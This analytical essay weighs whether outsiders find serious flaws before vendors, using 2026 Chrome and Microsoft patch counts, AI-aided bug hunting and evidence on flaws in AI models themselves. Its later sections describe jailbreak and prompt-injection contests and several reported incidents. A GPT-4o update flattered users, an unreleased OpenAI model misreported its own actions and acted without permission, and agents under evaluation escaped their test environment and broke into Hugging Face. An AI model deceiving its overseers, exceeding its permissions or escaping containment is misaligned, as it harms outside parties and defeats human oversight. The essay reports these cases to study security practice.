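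The more important result for vendors is that 77% of the first flaws also existed in earlier versions. Those flaws had passed the testing of at least one earlier release and stayed hidden while people used it. Relative to the wait for the second flaw, the honeymoon (the time from release to the discovery of the first flaw) was short for these older flaws and almost twice as long when the first flaw was in new code. Attackers who know the old code can use that knowledge on the next release.

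This can be true even though Google found that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. Suppose 95% of the code in a release is old, and the new code has five times as many flaws per line. For every 95 flaws in the old code there are then 25 in the new code, so 79% of the flaws are in the old code. A vendor with limited time would find more flaws per hour by examining the new code, but would leave most of the flaws in place.

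Clark and colleagues' figures are also evidence against a simple link between release and discovery. A new release gives outsiders something new to study, but the first flaw they find is often an old mistake. Another month of testing before the release might not have exposed it, since years of use had not.

### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

Discovery after release is not logically necessary, since no theorem prevents a vendor from proving a whole product correct against a specification before selling it. But the vendor cannot prove that the specification covers everything its customers would consider a breach. Meltdown, for example, broke a rule that everyone took for granted and that processor tests did not check. Any product, however well proved, could therefore still have a flaw, but this does not show that it does.

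For large software written in the usual way, it is statistically expected that outsiders will find some serious flaws first. Suppose that a vendor releases a product with 100 serious flaws and that outsiders have only a 5% chance of being first to each. If the finds are independent, the chance that outsiders are first to at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

If a vendor has an independent 95% chance of finding each flaw before release, the chance that it misses at least one is 5% for a product with one flaw and 40% for a product with ten. With many flaws, the vendor will almost certainly miss at least one, so the discovery of a flaw after release is little evidence of how well the vendor is doing.

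The same calculation applies to attackers, although their chances are much smaller. Google's count of zero-days for 2025 was about 0.2% of the flaws published that year. If each flaw in a product has that chance of becoming a zero-day, a product with 1,000 flaws has an 86% chance of at least one, while a product with ten has a 2% chance. Real chances differ widely between products, since attackers prefer phones and firewalls to calendar programs. But a vendor that removes most of the flaws in a product can make a zero-day unlikely, even if it cannot rule one out.

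The number of flaws left at release depends partly on how much the vendor chooses to spend. Anderson explains that a rational vendor may release early because software markets often reward the first product to attract many users, since other companies then build on it and customers find it costly to leave. He sums up this attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security can also make a product harder for other developers to build on, and the vendor needs those developers. His later paper on open and closed systems describes how a vendor might decide when to release. Salaried testers find fewer bugs over time, so each bug costs more to find, and the vendor stops testing when removing another would cost more than the damage it could do in a trial release.

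In that calculation, the vendor counts only its own costs. Customers bear much of the damage from a break-in, so the best release date for the vendor may be too early for them. Some flaws also reach customers even though the vendor could have fixed them without having to search for them. Clark and colleagues report that about 21% of the flaws carried over from earlier versions into new releases, and 34% in closed-source products, were already public when the new release came out.

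Preventing some kinds of flaws is also becoming less expensive. A proof like seL4's still costs too much for most software, but Android's developers spend about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++, and they withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. A vendor that can use Rust may therefore have fewer memory errors in new code at no extra cost. Old C and C++ code presents a harder choice, because rewriting it is expensive and can introduce new mistakes, but if it is left alone, people will keep finding its flaws after release.

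## Whether AI-aided search lets vendors find flaws first

The argument that outsiders will find some serious flaws first depends on outsiders searching more than the vendor, or differently. In 2026, Google, Microsoft and other large vendors began using AI to search their own code on a much larger scale than before. By the summer, Google was finding more than 90% of the flaws it fixed in new versions of Chrome. But in the autumn, outsiders reported most of the critical flaws in several releases, and many of those reports came from AI companies.

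### How an AI system searches its maker's code

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a system that the Chrome security team built around Gemini, Google's AI model, early that year. The model works inside a harness, which is ordinary software that feeds it code, gives it tools and collects its findings. The harness can also run other companies' models, since models have different strengths.

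The models start by reading the source code, and they can also consult every earlier CVE record for Chrome and the code's full change history. Developers add files that explain which parts of the program may trust which others, because a missing check is a vulnerability only where someone untrusted can supply the data. A separate "critic" agent also reads these files, presumably to reject suspected flaws that are based on a misunderstanding. Google runs the models over the same code several times because they don't find the same flaws on every run.

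A suspected flaw then goes through triage, as outsiders' reports do. The system discards spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the flaw on the affected versions, works out when it entered the code, rates its severity and sends it to the responsible developer. Triage used to take people from five minutes to half an hour or more per report. To fix the flaw, one agent writes several possible corrections, a critic chooses among them and other agents write tests. A developer reviews the result.

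Fuzzing is still especially effective for flaws that arise when distant parts of the code interact, so Google continues to use it as well.

One flaw the system found early on had been in Chrome's code for more than 13 years. Chrome runs web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process that cannot open the user's files. An attacker who had already taken over that process could have used the flaw to make the main browser read files on their behalf. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-3545, with a severity score of 9.8, and reports that Google fixed it in Chrome 145. Outsiders had been reporting flaws in Chromium throughout that time, but this one remained until Google's models found it.

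### Who found the flaws in Chrome

Chrome releases used to contain few security fixes. Chrome 143, from late 2025, had 13, according to the release notes reprinted by FreeBSD. Google's staff found nearly half of the less severe flaws fixed in one April 2026 release, according to SecurityWeek. The first version of Chrome 148 then fixed 127 flaws, according to heise online's *Google Chrome*, and the number of fixes per release kept rising.

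| Chrome release, 2026 | Flaws fixed | Reported by outsiders | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148, update in mid-May | 79 | 20 | 25% |
| 148, update in late May | 151 | 17 | 11% |
| 149, June | 429 | 58 | 14% |
| 150, about the end of June | 382 | 24 | 6% |
| 151, July | 370 | 21 | 6% |
| 152, late August | 327 | 28 | 9% |
| 158, 17 November | 204 | At least 54 | At least 26% |

The May figures come from two 2026 PCWorld articles, *Chrome 148 update fixes 79 vulnerabilities, including 14 critical* and *Google just patched 150+ Chrome vulnerabilities, 22 of them critical*. For Chrome 149, an article reposted on longform.social gives Google's count of 371 flaws found internally, which leaves 58 found by outsiders. SecurityWeek's *Chrome 149 Patches 429 Vulnerabilities* sorts the same flaws by severity and attributes about 53 to outsiders. Some of SecurityWeek's numbers are rounded, so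 the two counts agree well enough.

The figure for Chrome 150 is less certain. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches 382 Chrome Vulnerabilities* credits Google with finding 358 of the 382, but a copy of Google's release notes gives a total of 433. Google may have added flaws to the list after publishing it. The outside share was 5.5% if Google found all 51 extra flaws, and 17% if outsiders found them all. For Chrome 151, SecurityWeek reports that Google found 349 flaws and outsiders found 21. Google's notes for Chrome 152 credit outsiders for 28 flaws, including one reported by Mozilla and one by Microsoft's browser team.

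The minimum for Chrome 158 combines two sources. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome 158 Patches 204 Vulnerabilities*, counts five outside reports that Google had paid for and 36 whose rewards it had yet to decide. Google's release notes, *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), list at least 13 more, with no reward, from a researcher at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

In Atefi and colleagues' data, outsiders filed 60% of Chromium's reports in 2021, so a share of 6% to 9% is a huge drop. The older figure counts reports, including duplicates and flaws in development versions, but the drop is far too large for that to explain. Silent fixes are also an unlikely explanation, because Google has promised to publish every security flaw that reaches the stable version, whoever finds it.

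Outsiders found at least as many flaws as before, but their share fell because the number Google found itself grew much faster. Outsiders reported 58 flaws in Chrome 149 alone, more than four times the total from all sources in Chrome 143. Chrome 149 and 150, including their later updates, fixed 1,072 flaws, more than the previous 23 major versions combined.

Google also changed its bounty in ways that may have lowered the outside share. By March it had received more reports than in all of 2025. It then revised the rules to favour flaws that its own search was missing and reports that its automated triage could process. SecurityWeek reports that Google lowered payments in April. Two researchers earned $43,000 each for critical flaws that month, while the two critical flaws with published rewards in September's Chrome 154 earned $5,000 and $2,500. Four payments are too few to measure the cut.

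### The critical flaws of the autumn

A flaw rated critical matters more to users than many minor ones, and here Google's lead disappeared.

| Chrome release, 2026 | Critical flaws | Reported by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 149, June | 22 | 3 |
| 152, late August | 10 | 1 |
| 154, 22 September | 11 | 9 |
| 156, 20 October | 6 | 5 |
| 156, update on 27 October | 4 | 4 |
| 158, 17 November | 6 | 4 |

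Outsiders reported 22 of the 27 critical flaws in the last four releases. Fourteen of those came from Xinyang Ge, whom Arntz (2026), in *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*, identifies as a researcher at Anthropic. Some of the credits mention help from Claude, and others give only Ge's name. Google credited another critical flaw to OpenAI's Codex Security in its 20 October notes, and all four in its 27 October notes to Ge. Traditional outside researchers still reported critical flaws too. In its September notes, Google credited three to researchers at the security firm STAR Labs and four others to individuals.

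Ge and Google seem to have searched Chrome differently. Ge's 14 critical flaws were in 13 components, including those that lay out pages, play audio and help disabled users. Google found 14 critical flaws in the five releases from Chrome 152 onwards, in nine components, including the code for casting to a television. Only Skia, a graphics library, appears on both lists. The numbers are small and Chrome has many components, so the lists would differ somewhat by chance. The small overlap still fits the earlier evidence that a new searcher finds flaws that a thorough one has missed.

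This is weaker evidence that outsiders have an advantage. Google could pay to use Claude, and its harness already accepts models from other companies. A vendor could buy the same advantage if Ge's success came from a better model, but perhaps not if it came from Ge's choice of where to look. Google also made its severity guidelines easier to apply automatically during 2026, so a flaw rated "critical" in June may not be exactly comparable with one rated "critical" in November.

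Attackers were still finding flaws. Four days after the record release of Chrome 149, Google issued an emergency fix for a flaw that was already being exploited and was not among the 429, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day; V8 Flaw Chains for OS Access* (2026). By September, the year's count of Chrome zero-days had reached seven. An outside researcher at Seoul National University reported the seventh, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome 153 Patches Seventh Zero-Day of 2026* (2026).

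### From finding a flaw to protecting users

Finding a flaw first doesn't protect users until the vendor fixes it, and the number of flaws being found seems to have created a backlog of unfixed ones. Google had known about roughly 190 of the 327 flaws in Chrome 152 since at least May, about three months before the release. These included six of the nine critical flaws that Google found itself. An outsider had reported one medium-severity flaw in September 2021.

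An attack during such a wait would still be a zero-day. Google could move faster when it chose to. OpenAI reported the critical flaw on 15 October, and Google fixed it in the 20 October release.

A fix also takes time to reach users. Chromium's code is public, so attackers can see a fix in the main copy of the code, typically weeks before a regular release would bring it to most users. To shorten this gap, Google copies fixes for serious flaws directly into the current stable version. It was moving to a new major version every two weeks, with weekly security updates, and had begun testing two security updates a week. An update takes effect only after the browser restarts, which users often put off.

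### Microsoft's record months

Microsoft publishes most of its fixes once a month, on Patch Tuesday. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday*, from May 2026, states that the company discovered "a greater share" of that month's flaws than in earlier months. It found many of them using AI, including a new harness that runs several models. Microsoft gave no percentage, so the note doesn't show what share outsiders found.

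The totals then rose quickly. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 200 flaws in June, and Krebs on Security (2026) counted at least 570 in July. There were about 400 in August and 974 in September. Otto (2026), in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, reports 1,413 for October and 1,094 for November.

Other outlets publish different totals for the same months. Microsoft's Edge browser uses Chromium's code, so Microsoft also ships Google's fixes, and some journalists count them. Rapid7 counted 200 flaws in June, excluding 360 browser flaws that would have raised the total to 560. Including Chromium's flaws also means counting flaws that Google found as part of Microsoft's release. Microsoft has since stopped listing Chromium's flaws individually in its security guide.

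*Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) reports 141 more flaws for November than Otto does, though both counts are above 1,000. The extra flaws may be in other companies' code, but neither article explains the difference. Muncaster's figure would not be a record if October's total was 1,413.

On 30 November, KBY Technologies put Microsoft's total for the year at 5,552 flaws, with 21 exploited, compared with 23 in 2025. That total is plausible. Using Otto's figure for November, the monthly totals from June to November add up to 4,651. This leaves 901 for January to May, or about 180 a month, slightly below June's 200, which Krebs on Security described as a record at the time.

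The number of exploited flaws is harder to check because it depends on when the analyst stops counting. Rapid7 notes that several of May's flaws entered CISA's catalogue in the days after Microsoft released the fixes. If KBY's numbers are right, attackers exploited about 0.4% of the flaws Microsoft fixed in 2026, and the number they exploited hardly changed while the number of fixes rose steeply.

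One possible explanation for this pattern is that attackers would never have found or wanted most of the extra flaws. Another is that vendors, by searching, removed some flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, while AI helped attackers find others. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports and passes them to vendors, told readers in September that active exploits had not risen in step with discoveries "yet", CyberScoop reported. In November, Childs argued that attackers were using fewer zero-days in Microsoft's products because AI is better at working backwards from a fix than at finding flaws in software whose source code is secret.

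That last point favours vendors of closed software. Microsoft's staff can give a model the Windows source code, while most outsiders can give it only the compiled program. Google has no such advantage with Chromium because its source code is public, which may be one reason outsiders could catch up there so quickly.

### What kinds of flaws AI finds

Google Threat Intelligence Group compared flaws it judged likely to be AI discoveries with all others disclosed from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic reports that half of the likely AI discoveries let an attacker remotely run code on a victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others.

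| Google's risk rating | Likely found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Above medium | About 3% | About 3% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the published low- and medium-risk shares. Flaws found with AI were much less likely to be trivial, but no more likely to be in the highest grades.

Google's analysts attribute the difference largely to the targets people choose, since research programmes tend to direct AI agents at infrastructure and the boundaries between users' privileges. The difference does not show that AI is inherently more likely to find dangerous flaws, and an experienced person with the same instructions might produce a similar list. The data also miss many AI finds, because CVE records have no standard way to mark them and cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting an identifier. Vendors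 that scan their whole codebase also seem to find many minor flaws. Of the 327 flaws in Chrome 152, more than three-quarters were of medium or low severity.

Microsoft reported that AI was mostly finding familiar types of flaws in code that its staff had already studied closely, and that outsiders were reporting similar ones. This fits the expectation that people using similar tools will often find the same flaws. Because most of the flaws were of familiar types, the 2026 totals are weak evidence about new kinds of attack like Meltdown.

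The best-known attempt to give defenders a head start is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and offered it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

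A vendor mainly needs to find flaws, while an attacker also has to turn them into working exploits. A model that improves mostly at writing exploits helps defenders show which flaws are urgent, but it helps attackers more once they can get a similar model. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable, quoted by Krebs on Security, cites a test in which Mythos Preview wrote working demonstrations for 13 of 14 known flaws that Microsoft had rated less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Those ratings assumed human attackers, so an administrator who used them to postpone updates would now be taking a larger risk.

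### The case that vendors can drain the supply

Old code that nobody changes contains a finite number of flaws, so each one a vendor fixes leaves fewer to find. Earlier measurements, such as those for OpenBSD, showed a slow decline because people could examine only so much code. A model can read all of Chrome and read it again the next month. The 13-year-old flaw suggests that models can find flaws in places where outsiders had long found none.

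Vendors have advantages over most outsiders, including internal records of earlier flaws and access to developers who can explain what the code is supposed to do. They can also search new code before it ships. Google scans every proposed change to Chrome each day, and in May this kept more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, at least one of them serious. The scan can catch a type of mistake that older tools miss, in which a harmless change in one place makes distant code unsafe.

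If both efforts succeed, old flaws would become fewer and few new ones would replace them, so outsiders would have less to find, however good their tools. For the argument to hold, vendors need only remove enough flaws that finding the next one isn't worth an attacker's effort.

The Chrome data so far show little sign that the supply of flaws is running down. The four monthly releases from Chrome 149 to 152 fixed an average of 377 flaws each. Chrome 153, 154, 156 and 158, released after Google moved to two-week intervals, averaged 224, or about 450 every four weeks. These figures exclude the smaller updates between major versions. They also count fixes rather than discoveries, so with a backlog of several months, a decline in discoveries would show up late. A clear fall during 2027 would be much better evidence than anything available now.

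The number of flaws left to find also depends on who is searching. A different model, or next year's version of the same one, may find a dozen flaws in a component where Google's models now find almost nothing new. This is partly why Google repeats its scans.

### The case that outsiders will still come first

Outsiders have many of the tools that vendors have, as the autumn's critical flaws in Chrome showed. Google is among the richest companies in the world, makes its own AI models and had been searching intensively for months, yet Ge, a researcher at another company, reported more than half of the critical flaws in four releases. An attacker with a similar model would have kept those flaws secret instead of reporting them to Google. Attackers had already begun using AI to find flaws and to write exploits from published fixes.

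Each fix also reveals a flaw to attackers, and the vendor's search produces many fixes. A company that received 1,413 Microsoft fixes in October had to install them, check that nothing broke and then do the same with more than 1,000 others in November. A hospital that tests every update before installing it may be exposed to more known flaws than before, even though the newest version of its software is safer.

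Developers also keep adding new code, and the May figures give only a rough idea of how well pre-release scanning catches flaws in it. Google blocked just over 20 flaws before release that month, while three Chrome 148 updates fixed 357 that had already reached users. This comparison makes the scan look worse than it is, because the 357 had built up over many years, while the blocked flaws came from recent changes. Judging the scan would require the number of new flaws it missed in May. Google has not published that number and cannot know it yet, because those flaws may take years to find.

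For the same reason, most of the flaws that vendors found in 2026 still fit the rule that serious flaws come to light after release. Google's notes list flaws in versions already in use, and Microsoft's monthly fixes are for products its customers have installed. AI changed who found these flaws more than it changed when they were found. The share of Chrome flaws found by outsiders fell sharply for a few months, but the fraction found after release may even have risen, because the models uncovered old flaws that might otherwise have stayed unknown.

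Most vendors cannot copy Google's system because it depends on a large security team, plentiful computing power and developers free to review hundreds of fixes a month. Other big companies have also sped up their patching. Adobe moved to two rounds of fixes a month and, by the count in Zero Day Initiative's *The October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), fixed 174 flaws in October. Krebs on Security lists Cisco, Mozilla and Oracle among the vendors releasing updates more often. A volunteer who maintains a program alone may be able to rent a good model for an afternoon, but still has to check its findings and write the fixes.

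Even Google depends on software that others maintain. Chrome and its related projects use more than 2,300 pieces of outside software, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form. Google and other donors have given $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers deal with vulnerability reports, and Google helped found Akrites, a project that collects such reports and passes them on. For many small projects, the first to search the code thoroughly with AI will be an outsider, whether a researcher, a large company that uses the code or an attacker.

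## How flaws in AI models are found, and whether the argument carries over to them

Companies that use AI models to search for flaws also sell those models, which have flaws too. People use the phrase "AI vulnerability" for three problems. The first is an ordinary software flaw, which is a mistake in the programs around a model, such as the server that passes users' requests to it. The second is a rule-breaking input, which makes a model do something its developer meant it to refuse. A jailbreak is one that a user writes to get a forbidden answer. A prompt injection is one that somebody plants in a web page or document so that an AI agent reading it acts against its user. The third is unprovoked behaviour, which is harm that a model does in normal use without anyone intending it, such as misreporting its own actions.

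Only ordinary software flaws have a large public count. Markovic reports that Google's analysts tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026, more than 1,500 of which became public in 2026. The monthly average roughly quadrupled, from at most 48 in 2025 to at least 187 in 2026, while the average for all software about doubled. Part of the difference is presumably due to the amount of new AI software people wrote and installed.

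Half of the 2026 flaws were in frameworks that connect models to tools and direct AI agents through a series of steps. Another 212 were in the programs that run models and deliver their answers. Nearly a quarter of those 212 came from interfaces that did not check who was calling, or from servers that let strangers send requests through them. Programmers made such mistakes long before language models existed. The flaws get CVE records and fixes in the usual way, so the evidence about other software applies to them directly.

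### Why CVE records fit models poorly

Some rule-breaking inputs cause an ordinary security breach. If a planted message makes an agent send a customer list to a stranger, somebody has broken a security rule, just as if they had exploited a memory error. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe this view, which judges a flaw by its outcome, and a competing view that AI flaws are special because they exploit rules a model has inferred from data. Judging by outcome works well for the leaked customer list but less well for a jailbreak that produces a rude poem. It doesn't help with a model that flatters its users, because nobody has broken into anything.

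A CVE record depends on people being able to agree on whether a flaw exists. They could agree about Heartbleed because a server should never return memory that the sender did not supply. Developers write rules for models too, but mostly in ordinary language, and many are matters of degree. For example, a model should be encouraging but not flattering, and should explain how diseases spread but not help anyone start an epidemic. Careful reviewers can disagree about whether an answer breaks such a rule.

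A model can also give different answers to the same input, so a flaw may show up on some attempts and not on others. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) requires that reported attacks that hijack agents work at least 50% of the time. Any such threshold is hard to apply with only a few trials. Suppose a reviewer tries each reported attack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of being accepted, while one with a true success rate of 60% has a 17% chance of being rejected.

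The last difficulty is that flaws in AI models are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. OpenSSL's developers closed Heartbleed by adding a missing check, and anyone could confirm that the fix worked. A developer usually responds to a jailbreak by training the model further or by adding a filter that checks its inputs and outputs. That may reduce the attack's success rate from, say, 40% to 2%, and a reworded version may still work. OpenAI's bounty considers flaws outside its listed categories only if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This condition helps the staff who handle reports, but it excludes many of the flaws that are hardest to fix.

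It is also unclear how many records one weakness should get. Under the CVE rules, products with the same vulnerable code share an identifier. Models from different companies may share no code or training run, but the same attack text can work against several of them.

### What developers accept from outsiders

Outside researchers can report a flaw to a developer only if the developer has a way to receive reports, and many don't. Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 96 of them (36%) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

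| Reported problem | Share that accept it |
|---|---|
| Breach of an ordinary security goal | 91% |
| Copying a model through its answers | 90% |
| Inputs altered so that a model misreads them | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 27% |
| False statements presented as fact | 17% |

The percentages presumably cover only policies that mention the problem, since so few companies mention AI flaws at all. They follow the division between security and behaviour fairly closely. Companies mostly accept reports of stolen data or models, and mostly decline reports that a model produced output it should not have.

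Most companies have not addressed the question. Piao and colleagues class 115 of the 264 as silent because they take vulnerability reports but do not mention AI. They class another 103 as restrictive, but 96 of these have no reporting channel, so only about seven have a policy that excludes AI reports. The 46 companies that explain which AI reports they want typically develop models.

The problems that companies exclude also reach the public most often. Piao and colleagues matched 47 of the companies to 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures from journalists, users and researchers. Most of the incidents concerned the content a system produced, whereas company policies and academic papers concentrated on technical attacks. The database is a poor guide to how common each problem is, because a journalist is more likely to write about an offensive chatbot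 than about a copied model. But it shows that people outside the companies notice unprovoked behaviour even without a bounty.

OpenAI runs several bounty programmes with different rules. Its security bounty, which covers ordinary flaws in its products, rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 accepts reports of hijacked agents and other harmful actions by them, but not jailbreaks. OpenAI covers jailbreaks in private programmes on particular dangers. In *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, from July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole set of forbidden biology questions. Participants apply to join and sign a confidentiality agreement.

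There are good reasons to keep a working biology jailbreak secret, but secrecy prevents outsiders from counting how many have been found. Even the figure of 409 doesn't show what share of the flaws outsiders found, because OpenAI has not published how many comparable flaws its own staff found.

### Contests and government tests

Public contests provide the largest counts of inputs that make models break their rules. Organisers give participants access to several models and a list of things the models should not do, then record which attempts succeed.

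| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 conversations |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Average successes per participant | About 31 | About 19 |

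The two success rates are almost the same, but the contests had different tasks and may have counted attempts differently, so the rates are weak evidence of whether models became safer between them. In the 2025 contest, every model repeatedly broke every rule the organisers tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sponsored the 2026 contest together with AI developers.

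Neither total is a count of distinct flaws. The organisers of the 2026 contest removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model with the same goal, so a copy with one word changed counted as another attack. The contest covered 13 models and 37 forbidden behaviours, which makes at most 481 combinations, with an average of 18 successful attacks for each. An analyst could report 8,648 flaws, or at most 481, or far fewer if a handful of underlying weaknesses account for all the attacks.

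Outsiders' share of the flaws found depends on what the analyst counts as a flaw. Suppose a developer's staff find 40 rules that a model can be made to break, and outsiders find 10 more, using 1,000 different wordings. If the analyst counts rules for both groups, the outside share is 20%. If the analyst counts wordings for outsiders but rules for staff, it is 96%.

The UK AI Security Institute has also tested models itself, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (UK government, December 2025) covers two years of work on more than 30 systems. Posing as attackers, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. No comparable result exists for ordinary software, where a skilled team can spend weeks on one product and find nothing serious.

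Breaking the safeguards was becoming harder, at least for some systems. For two leading models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into defence. Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, and the same model could be much easier to break on others. More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance among models in a contest the institute ran with the company Gray Swan.

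These results cover models released up to October 2025. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new training methods and testing by staff and outsiders. An expert may therefore need much longer to find a flaw today, but a determined person could still find one if it took hours instead of minutes, or days instead of hours.

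The developers do not pay the institute, so it is an outsider by the standard that counts Intel's hired testers as part of Intel. However, it works with the developers' cooperation and tells them what it finds. Its results show that outsiders can find these flaws, but not that they do so before a company's own staff.

### Three cases of unprovoked behaviour

In contests and jailbreak tests, people try to make a model misbehave. Three OpenAI cases show how harmful behaviour is found when nobody has tried to provoke it.

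On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model had begun flattering them and agreeing with bad ideas, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for flattery. The results of its standard tests and of a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

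Users get the credit for finding this flaw, although testers had felt uneasy about the model before release. Their vague impression is hard to compare with the thousands of complaints that came afterwards. A tester who suspected a flaw in a browser could have settled the matter by building a demonstration. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's judgement against conflicting measurements, with no agreed line between a friendly model and a flattering one.

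OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had or had not done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

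This is direct evidence that a developer's own tests can catch unprovoked behaviour before customers encounter it. OpenAI also had unusual reason to look for this kind of behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that some AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025, but in September 2026 it was testing for deception and unauthorised actions. As with Heartbleed, someone had to think of the test before it could expose the problem.

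The decision was again a matter of degree. Calling a model "more deceptive than its predecessor" implies that the predecessor, which customers already had, was somewhat deceptive too. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra did not quite meet the company's standard. A count of flaws found after release would not include this case.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own testing caused a security breach when AI agents it was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in and that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated, also played a key role. The agents had escaped their test environment, and OpenAI has since been isolating such environments more strictly.

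| Case | When the behaviour appeared | What the developer's tests did | Effect outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | After release | Missed it, apart from some testers' unease | Users received flattering answers for several days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Before release | Caught it | None reported |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | During an evaluation | Gave the agents the opportunity | A break-in at another company |

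Finding a flaw in ordinary software before release normally means finding it before it can hurt anyone. But an AI agent can attack other companies while it is still being tested, if it has the ability and a way out of the laboratory. Judged by release date, the Hugging Face case would count as an early find, even though it harmed an outside company. For agents, the date a model first gets tools and a network connection can matter more than the date customers get it.

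OpenAI responded by treating its own research as a source of risk. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, lists more secure research environments and wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. The company also required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model follows its developers' intentions, before staff could use it.

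### The software argument applied to models

The argument about ordinary software starts from the premise that a complex system still has flaws when its vendor releases it. The evidence for this premise is at least as strong for AI models, since the UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Nobody has proved a model correct, as developers did for the operating-system core seL4. Such a proof needs an exact specification, and nobody has written one for behavior such as "helpful but not flattering".

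Testing covers only part of what a model can do, as it does for software. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. An ordinary program that reads text has just as many possible inputs, but a programmer can often read the code and see that it treats huge groups of them alike. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can yet work out from those numbers what the model will do with every message of a given kind. Testers of models therefore depend much more on trying examples.

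Testing a model on sample conversations is a weak way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of a million. A developer that tests it in 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of never seeing the behaviour. If customers then hold 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. Users can therefore discover the behaviour after release because it happens to them, even if they are no more skilled than the developer's testers.

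Customers also use models in ways the developer did not test, and the software they build around a model changes what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute reported that, on one test of programming ability in late 2024, the best such software raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with only basic tools. The gap had shrunk by late 2025. Where a gap remains, a developer that tests only the model is testing a weaker system than the one its customers will build.

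The premise that outsiders search differently holds for rule-breaking inputs, with some limits. Hundreds or thousands of people enter the contests, and they bring tricks and languages that a developer's staff may not have considered. But outsiders attacking a model that runs on the provider's computers can only send inputs and read the answers, whereas Chromium's outside researchers can read all of its source code. The developer's staff can also examine the model's internal activity, try it without its filters and compare it with earlier versions, so their advantage in access over outsiders is larger than Google's is with Chrome.

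So outsiders will probably find some of the inputs that make a model break its rules before its developer does. The stronger claim, that only adversaries will find some flaws, is more clearly false for models than for software. Ordinary customers noticed GPT-4o's flattery while using it for everyday tasks, and adversaries are not especially good at noticing that a model has become too agreeable.

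### What a provider can do after release

A company that sells a program usually cannot see what its customers do with it, but the provider of a hosted model receives every message and produces every answer, including those of attackers. Attackers can test a software zero-day in private and use it against a few victims, while each use of a jailbreak leaves a copy in the provider's systems. OpenAI monitored its internal use of GPT-6 Astra in this way, covering each agent's full series of actions and its written reasoning.

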